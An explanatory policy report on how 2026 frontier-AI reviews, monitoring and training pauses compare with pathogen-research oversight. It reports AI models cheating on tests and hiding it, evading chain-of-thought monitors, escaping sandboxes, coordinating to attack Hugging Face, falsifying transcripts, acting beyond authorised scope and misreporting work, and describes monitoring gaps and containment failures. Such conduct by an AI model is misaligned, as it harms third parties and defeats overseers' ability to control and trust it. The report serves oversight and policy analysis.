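On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks to strengthen the safeguards, which it now said were good enough for release. OpenAI would not give a release date that day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), but the release began two days later. Under the terms quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), a limited set of organisations would get the model first, followed by paying ChatGPT users and software developers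 "over the coming days".

The release came with several restrictions:

- Advanced hacking work was open only to a small group of testers at first. Vetted defenders would get more access later, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
- Accounts that looked risky got a version of Astra that refused more requests.
- Software would monitor the model's reasoning and actions, and could pause or end a task.

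OpenAI warned that the monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It also admitted that the monitor could miss bad behaviour or step in too late. P3CO reviewers also approved the two bird flu projects with conditions, but OpenAI set the conditions for itself.

OpenAI released Astra despite some unfavourable findings in its own card. Astra's chain of thought revealed less about misbehaviour than Sol's had, and Astra was better at escaping notice when testers told it to hide what it was doing. The company's main argument for the release was that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions.

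AISI's tests complicated that argument. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be a simulation, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. AISI was still doing follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card.

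These findings were in the card on September 3, so OpenAI knew about them when it decided. The security company Socket complained in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement had left them out. On September 28, AISI published its own account, in which Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. Both results can be true, because the tests put Astra in different situations, but the announcement included only the favorable one.

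The release came 27 days after the first warning, less than a third of the 90 days the 2026 policy allows for a pathogen review. OpenAI could move quickly because it already had a framework, a working model, and months of work on earlier safeguards. It also didn't have to persuade anyone outside the company.

### The slow part is making the tests

A test can take hours to run but months to make. METR's time horizon is a good example. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. To get the time horizon, METR looks for the task length at which the model's success rate falls to half.

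That works well if the model completes most of the short tasks and fails most of the long ones. If it also completes most of the long ones, the halfway point lies beyond nearly all the tasks, and METR has to estimate it from very few results. One more success can change the estimate a lot, so METR distrusts estimates above 16 hours.

Sol's cheating made this worse. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* describes how the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that this is beyond the range where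 METR trusts its test. METR doesn't consider either figure reliable.

The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one. At the doubling rate METR estimated in January, horizons would take more than 13 months to grow that much. A reviewer with only this result couldn't have told whether Sol was behind Claude Mythos Preview or a year ahead of it.

METR needs longer tasks to measure longer horizons. Someone has to think of a suitable piece of work, build the software environment for it, and write a scoring method that accepts good solutions and rejects bad ones. They also have to look for loopholes that models would exploit. Skilled people then have to do the same tasks to show how long the work takes a human. These human results are called baselines.

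Suppose a new test set has 50 tasks of 40 hours each, and three people attempt every task. That is 6,000 hours of skilled work, or about three months of full-time work for 12 people. At METR's January rate, the horizon would double in that time. Test makers therefore have to write tasks well beyond what current models can do, as Epoch and METR did with MirrorCode.

Biology tests take similar effort. For one test that OpenAI uses, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used and three questions about each. Other experts reviewed the material, and 12 more answered the questions to set a human baseline. Astra scored higher than the 80th-percentile expert, and OpenAI may retire the test because models could soon be too good for it to be useful. One of its newer tests relies on unpublished data from a 30-day laboratory experiment. OpenAI also found it hard to decide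 what score should count as dangerous. It surveyed 14 outside experts and still calls its thresholds preliminary.

Small mistakes can ruin a test. In another of OpenAI's biology tests, each question had five possible answers, and the model wasn't supposed to know that only one was correct. Some unfinished models worked this out from a label in the test software that contained "single_true". OpenAI discovered this by reading the models' transcripts and has retired the test.

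Some tests are much quicker to make. OpenAI could assemble its set of 20 recent software flaws in a few weeks because people constantly disclose new flaws and the scoring method already existed. The slow tests are mainly those that need human baselines or new laboratory data, and these include some of the tests for the most serious biological risks.

Evaluators must also make their tests safe. AISI gives models access to the open internet and disables some safety filters to see what they can do. During a routine hacking test in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI has since changed its security, and on October 1 it described the work that remained. A pathogen laboratory needs a secure building before it can start an experiment, and AI evaluators increasingly need something similar.

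### Whether the schedule sets the depth

Reviews of frontier models finish in time for release, perhaps because testing has become efficient. Evaluators reuse their tests, and the private firms that attack OpenAI's safeguards know them from earlier launches. AISI has built a tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough, so it can use computing power where more is needed. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's release when its staff found a problem.

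Reviews may also finish on time because testers stop when the launch date arrives. Apollo had three days and said this was not enough to support a conclusion. AISI never got to check GPT-5.5's final safeguards and was still investigating Astra when the first customers received it. If so, the public can't tell much about how thorough reviews are from whether they finish on time.

The second explanation fits the outsiders' tests better, while the first is more plausible for the company's own tests. OpenAI can delay a launch if its staff find something worrying, but an outside evaluator who needs another week has to ask the company for it. Companies may sometimes agree, and there is no public record of how often evaluators ask. Still, all three unfinished or inconclusive reviews came from outsiders, whose judgment the public has most reason to trust.

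A later launch would probably have helped AISI, which had experiments left to run. It would have helped METR much less with Sol, because METR already had the final model but lacked enough long tasks to measure it.

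## The training and release pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models under test had broken into other organisations' computers, and both companies halted some of their work. OpenAI halted work again in September after another breakout, and a week later it dropped a model it had planned to release in October. The training stops are the nearest AI counterpart of the 2014 funding pause, because both halted work already under way in response to safety failures.

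### The attack on Hugging Face

From July 7, OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on several models, using tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated software environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that some agents had accidentally received impossible tasks. These agents began looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. Eventually, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

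On July 11, about 700 of the agents began attacking Hugging Face. METR thinks they did so mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

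The attack faded after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, and METR does not know why so many ended then. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. It told the public the next day.

OpenAI could have acted sooner. The behaviour behind the attack emerged in its research systems in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI took more than two months to understand the problem, then quickly stopped work.

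### The summer pauses

OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models on research jobs in which they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each job. Some could resume under the new controls, while others needed changes first.

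For two weeks, OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each result. OpenAI gave no dates, but its August 18 announcement used the past tense, so the pause had probably ended before the public heard about it.

The largest planned training run was still on hold at that point. OpenAI restarted it on August 28, when new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1. If the hold on the largest run began on July 20, it lasted 39 days.

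The new requirements were that code written by a model run in stronger isolation, and that automated monitors watch all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was false, they were to stop the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Safety research moved to the new systems first, a priority a little like the exceptions NIH made during the 2014 pause.

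On July 23, Anthropic halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities. A week later it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). For several weeks it also paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic described both pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

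Neither company stopped releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the day after it halted the external evaluations, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run. Halting tests can make a release decision harder, because it cuts off evidence the decision should rest on.

### The September pause

On September 20, an OpenAI research model that should have been offline used a configuration error to query a public chatbot. It was only trying to identify the author of a blog post, but the incident came 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest training run with better safeguards.

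Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) says that monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began examining it soon afterwards. The automatic stop failed, and someone cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had allowed its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

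OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems to find other weaknesses. After July it had cut most of the systems' outside connections but kept some services for purposes such as logging. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's more reassuring finding that no route let agents "trivially exploit" a gap while hiding from its monitors.

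The pause ended on October 1, after 11 days. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has them practise browsing on stored copies of web pages. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model in development may not have completed its safety training, which makes containment more important than it is for a finished product. The company plans to keep the restriction until its safeguards improve enough, but has not said what improvements that would take.

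OpenAI disclosed the restart on October 23, three weeks after it happened. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

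OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop research jobs. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes a "Control Room" that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. This addresses the part of September's delay that came from carrying out the stop, but a person or software still has to decide to give the command.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model sometimes carried on without checking with the user, and used outside tools when that could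 be risky. OpenAI said the decision was separate from the training pause.

It is more like a refusal under P3CO than the 2014 pause. Reviewers examined one case and rejected it, while other work could continue. OpenAI also hoped to reuse the base model, so it stood to lose much less than a laboratory that abandons an experiment.

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on sale by November 21. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes its system card, which reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Poor reporting to users was one of Jain's two reasons for shelving version 6.1. Version 6.2 may report to users much better than 6.1 did, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing what standard OpenAI set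 and how far 6.1 fell short of it.

### How the stops compare with 2014

| | US funding pause, 2014 | OpenAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Accidents at government laboratories, after years of dispute over bird flu experiments | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | A model in training reached the internet |
| Who decided | The US government | OpenAI | OpenAI |
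| Scope | New federal money for certain flu, SARS and MERS experiments | Research jobs with code or internet tools, some reinforcement learning, and the largest planned run | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
| Condition for restarting | The funding department had to set up a review procedure | New isolation, monitoring and alignment requirements | Repairs to the weaknesses found, and no live internet |
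| Length | 1,159 days | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning; until August 28 for the largest run | 11 days |
| New rule | The P3CO framework | Stricter internal requirements, and a promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework | Frontier training stays offline |

The 2014 pause lasted more than 80 times as long as OpenAI's two-week pause. Some of the difference comes from the number of people who had to agree, but the conditions for restarting matter more. The government stopped the virus experiments until it had decided which were acceptable, a question that deeply divided scientists, whereas OpenAI stopped until its engineers had repaired and tested some systems. A comparable condition in 2014 would have let the flu laboratories restart as soon as the CDC had tightened its shipping procedures.

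OpenAI was still rewriting its Preparedness Framework on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it restarted the largest run ten days later. Writing the rules therefore hardly affected how long the work stopped. By November 18, OpenAI had added "safety cases", which are written arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

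A quick repair is attractive if the developer understands the fault, but OpenAI probably restarted before it understood its own systems well enough. Both the timing of the September breakout, so soon after the summer repairs, and the weaknesses that OpenAI's agents then found suggest this.

### What outsiders could learn in six weeks

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate how its agents had behaved. They published a 91-page report on August 26, which was 46 days after the attack began, and OpenAI's own report was 37 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

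Three investigators did the work during six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned one two-day visit, starting on the evening of July 29. OpenAI invited them back on August 5 to answer questions about the data raised in their first report, and again on August 15 to provide a fuller set of transcripts. The extra visits let them correct at least one mistake. They had assumed that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but learned on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had been directing much of the work.

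Their access was good in some ways, since they had the messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. METR took no payment but used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they checked also contained small falsifications by the agents under investigation.

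OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation, and its planned repairs. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did in a particular week, but could not determine whether OpenAI had fixed the cause.

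OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR also admits that the possibility that companies might stop inviting outsiders in affected some judgment calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its findings. A commenter on the version posted on the LessWrong forum, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, by law if necessary.

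METR also wants broader inquiries, in which investigators can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies would work. These could take weeks or months, though a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The six weeks are close to the five and a half weeks NSABB spent on the two bird flu papers in 2011. In both cases the reviewers had a narrow question and most of the material they needed. Independent reviewers can evidently work fast under those conditions, but in 2026 they needed the company's permission for almost every part of the review.

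### Pausing by choice

The stops are encouraging in one respect, because they show that a leading developer can halt its most advanced work for days or weeks and then resume it. OpenAI secured its research systems even though it said that doing so had brought "great cost and delays". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested in early August that OpenAI could be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks.

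But the companies chose when to stop and when to restart. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans to delay Astra. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for shelving the later model but argued that a private business should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

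A company can easily withdraw a promise to pause, as Anthropic had already shown in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its ability to control them. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to add safety measures while others pressed ahead, the least careful companies could end up setting the pace. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

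The worry about rivals is realistic, since Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days into the period OpenAI counts as its pause. But companies are often closely matched, so a promise that applies only to a clear leader would rarely bind anyone. Anthropic paused some training that summer without the old pledge, so a company may still stop when it has a problem it can fix in a few weeks. Neither company has yet had to choose whether to stop for a year while its competitors continued.

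## Whether a body on these timelines could keep up

People who doubt that such a body could keep up with AI can make their case in four steps:

1. Review of pathogen research takes years.
2. Frontier models change in months.
3. A review is useful only if it ends before a newer model replaces the one under review, and before the model is in wide use.
4. A body that worked as slowly as pathogen review would therefore fail with frontier models.

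Frontier models change within months, even if many of the changes are small. But most of the years spent on pathogen research review went into writing rules rather than deciding cases. And a late review is still useful for some models, though worthless for others.

### The pacing problem

The argument is a version of what Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls the pacing problem, "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant applied the idea to AI and used nanotechnology as a warning. He had heard people insist fifteen years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, yet the United States still had no law specific to it.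 Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) extends his argument to European regulation of AI.

The philosopher David Collingridge described a related difficulty in 1980. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow. For AI, that could mean learning what a model can do only after millions of people depend on it.

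Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, come closest to making the four-step argument about frontier AI. They compare the time a developer needs to build a model with the time an independent team needs to check it. A developer that trains or releases a new generation before anyone has properly assessed the problems of the last one accumulates what they call "review debt". A supervisor who inspects a system only after another has replaced it provides, in their words, "formal governance without effective control". They treat a widening gap between building time and checking time as a warning sign, but don't claim that checking must always be quicker.

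Other scholars doubt that law has to keep pace with technology at all. Aspray and Doty (2023), in *Does technology really outpace policy, and does it matter?*, set out 12 arguments that policy falls behind and seven criticisms of that view. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue in AI as Normal Technology's *Tech policy is only frustrating 90% of the time* that "policy does not have to move at the speed of tech", because policy is about what technology does to people. The Federal Trade Commission has used its existing powers against AI companies that made deceptive claims, and old anti-discrimination law still applies to discrimination by computers. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Value of Waiting* counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

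This is a good reply to anyone who wants a new statute for every new product. It is weaker as an argument against review before release, because a court that can punish fraud after the fact can't undo an outbreak. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that technology sometimes creates new threats that may need new law, but think this is relatively rare. Much of the dispute is about whether frontier models are one of these rare cases.

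People who agree that law lags behind draw different conclusions. In *Governing Emerging Technology*, Thierer (2022) calls "soft law" the second-best option because he thinks traditional regulation is so unlikely to work. Soft law includes guidelines, codes of conduct and other measures that nobody can directly enforce in court. An article in Lawfare suggests that rules should expire and that doing nothing may be best. Marchant also favours soft law but acknowledges its weakness. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez examined 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that commitments were kept.

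### Slow rules, faster decisions

Officials took years to write the rules for pathogen research, but decisions on individual cases seem to have been much quicker. The two P3CO reviews of 2018 took less than a year, perhaps far less, and the 2026 policy sets a target of 90 days. An AI review body working at a similar pace might take two or three years to get started and then about three months to review each model.

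That would be far better than taking years over each model, but only if the rules stayed usable. Suppose a rule required extra safeguards for any model that beat human experts on a particular biology test. Models may soon score too well for such a test to distinguish between them, as is happening with one of OpenAI's tests. If officials then took 449 days to agree on a replacement, as they did for the 2024 policy, developers could release several generations of models under the outdated rule.

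Broader wording would last longer, but the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argues that technology-neutral drafting does not keep laws effective as technology changes, and that the institutions around the law matter more. The disputes over "reasonably anticipated" support her. That phrase never became obsolete, but its breadth postponed the argument from the drafting of the rule to individual cases.

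### The recombinant DNA precedent

American scientists and officials once wrote rules for the new field of recombinant DNA research in about two years. Researchers in this field joined DNA from different species. By the summer of 1973, a group had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Biologists worried that such work might turn a harmless microbe into a dangerous one.

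The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes what followed. On July 26, 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in Science asking colleagues to stop this research until an international conference could assess the hazards. Everyone complied, although the moratorium was voluntary. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California, joined by lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines. An NIH committee wrote the guidelines, which the agency issued in July 1976.

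The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the response "remarkably swift". It took seven months to get from the letter to the conference and about 17 more to get from the conference to the guidelines, so here too officials spent longer writing the rules than outsiders spent advising on them. The total was still well under the 38 months of the later pause. (Counting from the summer of 1973, when scientists first asked the National Academy of Sciences to act, it took three years. But the bird flu dispute also started well before its pause.)

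NIH's power was one reason for the speed. It paid for the vast majority of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. Scientists were also already used to taking guidance from its committees. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* adds that NIH had the staff and the scientific standing to set laboratory standards. Federal, state and local legislators proposed laws, but none passed, so NIH didn't have to wait for them.

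The committee also had an easier question to answer, because its guidelines matched each type of experiment to a level of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, which was ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A reviewer could apply this scheme without deciding whether an experiment's benefits justified its risks, a question the 2015 assessment failed to resolve.

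The moratorium itself probably helped. The scientists who had stopped work were also advising on the rules, so they had both a reason to finish them and the means to do so. The laboratories that stopped work in 2014 had no such influence.

Few of these advantages exist in AI. No agency pays for most frontier models, and the leading developers already compete for customers and investors, whereas most of the biotechnology industry developed after the guidelines. If a new AI model set the record every 53 days, slightly slower than the pace during the 449-day rewrite, a committee that took two years, as NIH and the Asilomar scientists did, would see about 14 record-setting models appear before it finished.

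The guidelines are more encouraging as an example of rules that lasted. They could be amended, and within a few years experience had shown that the dangers were minimal. They were still in force almost fifty years later. NIH announced in September 2025 that it would modernise its biosafety oversight, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft of the policy that is to replace the guidelines. Some rules can therefore outlast the technology they were written for, provided somebody keeps revising the details.

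### When a late answer is still useful

A model can stay in use after a better one comes out. An older Opus model, for example, answers Fable 5.2's blocked requests, so a reviewer who found a serious fault in it would still be protecting people, even though it no longer leads any ranking.

A late review can also inform decisions about the next model, but some findings carry over better than others. If reviewers establish that a model can break into well-protected computers, they should presume that its successor can too, unless tests show otherwise. But a finding that a model can't do this is reassuring only about that model, because its successor may have learned how. Delay therefore reduces the value of reassuring findings much more than that of worrying ones, and a developer needs reassuring findings to justify a release.

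Findings about a model's behaviour are a less reliable guide to its successor, which may behave better or worse. In one of Apollo's simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data far more often than GPT-6 Astra, so a review of Sol finished just as Astra came out would have badly misled readers about Astra on that test. But GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting known obstacles.

Reviewers' findings about the company probably stay useful longest. A developer trains successive models with many of the same computer systems, the same monitoring software and much the same staff, so a weakness in them threatens the next model too. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI would still matter months later if the company had not fixed them, whichever model it was training.

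### Waiting or going ahead

The most obvious drawback of making a release wait for approval is that people go without the new model in the meantime. How much they lose depends on whether the developer can keep working during the review. If it can, and reviews of different models can run in parallel, a 90-day review delays every release by 90 days but doesn't make releases less frequent. The public would always be using models about 3.5 points behind on Epoch's index.

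If a developer had to stop work during each review, the delays would add up. Suppose a company built one model at a time, taking 70 days for each, the pace of Anthropic's Opus releases. If it couldn't start the next model until a 90-day review had finished, it would release one every 160 days.

How much a delay would hurt a company's competitive position depends on whether its rivals have to wait too. A typical model leads for about seven weeks, so if one company waited 90 days and its rivals did not, its model would usually lose its lead before going on sale. Large financial commitments add to the pressure to release quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. If a rule made all the developers it covered wait, they would have much less to fear from each other, though they would still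 worry about developers in countries outside its reach.

If the release goes ahead during the review, the public gets the benefits at once, along with any harm, which may not be visible at first. OpenAI took about two months to understand the behaviour that led to the attack on Hugging Face, even with full access to its own systems. Some damage also can't be undone. *The Moral Check* (2026) notes that taking down a repository or disclosing an incident afterwards can't recover stolen credentials or unmonitored copies of a model.

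A simple calculation helps to compare the two defaults. Suppose a review takes *D* days and a fraction *p* of models turn out to be dangerous. A safe model does *b* worth of good each day it is on sale, and a dangerous one does *h* worth of net harm. Then the average cost per model is:

- if every release waits, (1 − *p*) × *b* × *D* in lost benefits
- if every release goes ahead, *p* × *h* × *D* in harm

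The loss under either default is proportional to *D*, so doubling the length of a review doubles the loss. But *D* doesn't affect which default is better. Waiting is better if *h* ÷ *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. If one model in 20 is dangerous, waiting is better only if a dangerous model does more than 19 times as much harm per day as a safe one does good.

For enhanced viruses, waiting easily passes this test if one accepts that an escape could start a pandemic, because the delay slows down only a few laboratories. For AI, *b* is large and people disagree widely about *h* and *p*. This may be why governments could make virologists wait, while AI companies mostly decide for themselves. If review were faster, the disagreement would remain but matter less.

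The calculation assumes that harm builds up steadily and stops when the reviewers act. That assumption fails if a company publishes a dangerous model's weights, because a review that ends a week later is then hardly more useful than one that ends a year later. The third step of the argument is right about such models, but it is too strong for models that a company runs on its own computers, because a late review still shortens the exposure.

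### How many models at once

A body might be quick enough with one model and still have too many models to review. Little's law gives a rough idea of its workload. As MathWorld's *Little's Law* states it, the average number of items in a queuing system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one spends there:

*L* = *λW*

Here *L* is the number of models under review, *λ* (lambda) is the arrival rate and *W* is the length of a review. In *Little's Law*, Little and Graves introduce the idea with a woman who stores wine in her cellar. If she buys eight bottles a month and keeps each for ten months, she has 80 bottles on average.

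If a body reviewed only record-setting models, which arrive every 53 days, and each review took 90 days, it would have about 1.7 models under review at once (90 ÷ 53). It would be much busier if it had to review every notable release. Epoch's table lists 27 releases in 90 days of the summer of 2026, or roughly ten a month.

| What the body reviews | Arrival rate | Under review at once, 90 days each | Under review at once, 30 days each |
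|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models | One every 53 days | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| All notable releases | Ten a month | 30 | 10 |

P3CO reviewers received four projects while the framework was in force. If each review had taken 90 days, they would have had nothing to review for more than 85% of that time. A body with 30 cases open at once would be a very different kind of organisation.

Cutting the review from 90 days to 30 would reduce the number of open cases by two-thirds, but not necessarily the amount of work. Suppose one team needs 90 days to review a model, and ten models arrive each month. The body would need 30 teams. If it put three teams on each model and finished in 30 days, it would have ten open cases but still need 30 teams. It could manage with fewer people only if each review took less work, perhaps because software did more of the testing or reviewers asked fewer questions.

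Now suppose the body has only ten teams. Every three months, 30 models arrive and the teams finish ten, so the backlog grows by 20. After a year, 80 models are waiting, and a model that arrived then would wait two years for its 90-day review to start. Little's law wouldn't apply, because it requires a steady state and this queue keeps growing. Hiring 20 more teams would stop the growth, but each review would still take 90 days, so a body with enough teams could still be too slow.

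The averages also make the work look more even than it would be. Anthropic released Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 within five weeks in 2026, and other companies were releasing models at the same time. A body with just enough staff for an average month would fall behind in a busy one, so it would need extra people.

Regulators in other fields handle large numbers of products. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that favours requiring approval for frontier AI, notes that the US Food and Drug Administration had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. But a device with one stated medical use is much easier to test than a model people can use for almost anything, so the figure shows that an agency can handle many products, but not that it could handle general-purpose models. *Certified Safe* recommends several preparatory steps before any approval requirement.

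### What more speed would not fix

Hiring is harder than it looks in the calculation, because reviewers need different kinds of expertise. The U.S. Government wants experts in 13 fields on its new pathogen review body, from microbiology to law enforcement. A body for frontier models would need people who understand hacking, biological weapons and the ways models deceive their testers. Many of the people who know the most about these subjects work for the developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a supervisor may come to depend on the companies it oversees for expertise as well as information. A shorter deadline would increase that dependence, since the quickest way to understand a model is to ask the people who built it.

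A deadline also wouldn't settle what counts as an acceptable risk. After more than a decade of argument, experts still disagree about the benefits of enhancing pathogens. Customers' willingness to pay for AI is some evidence of its benefit, but it isn't evidence about the small chance of a disaster that harms people who never bought it. Reviewers could reach a decision in 30 days by choosing a threshold, but people who thought it too high or too low would object just as they would have after a year-long review.

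A review can be fast and still be secret. If P3CO had conducted its private reviews faster, its critics would have known just as little about them. Asilomar also drew complaints about secrecy, although journalists attended. Senator Edward Kennedy said the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

Political turnover might do the most damage, as the fate of the 2024 policy suggests. The 2026 policy gives the president's office final clearance over every agency's implementation plan. This may make the rules more consistent, but it also makes the system depend more on who is president. Even a body that could write its rules in six months would have to start again if the next administration disliked them.

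### The case for taking time

Some people think a lag between technology and rules is partly a good thing. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* points out that regulators need time to learn what a technology does. If they rush, they may write rules that are too strict or too lenient, or waste effort on a technology that soon fizzles out. AEI compares the choice to a financial option, because a government that waits keeps the valuable right to act later, when it knows more. But delay also burdens companies that want to use AI, because they don't know what rules they will eventually face.

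Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut make a more ambitious case in *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 article on gene editing in *Issues in Science and Technology*. They argue that Asilomar is a poor model because it dealt with too little. The organisers kept biosecurity and ethics off the agenda, and the scientists left out the deliberate release of modified organisms because they felt unable to assess the risks reliably. When companies later began selling genetically modified crops, the questions resurfaced in boycotts, lawsuits, import restrictions and a case at the World Trade Organization. On this account, the scientists saved time in 1975 partly by leaving the hardest arguments to other people.

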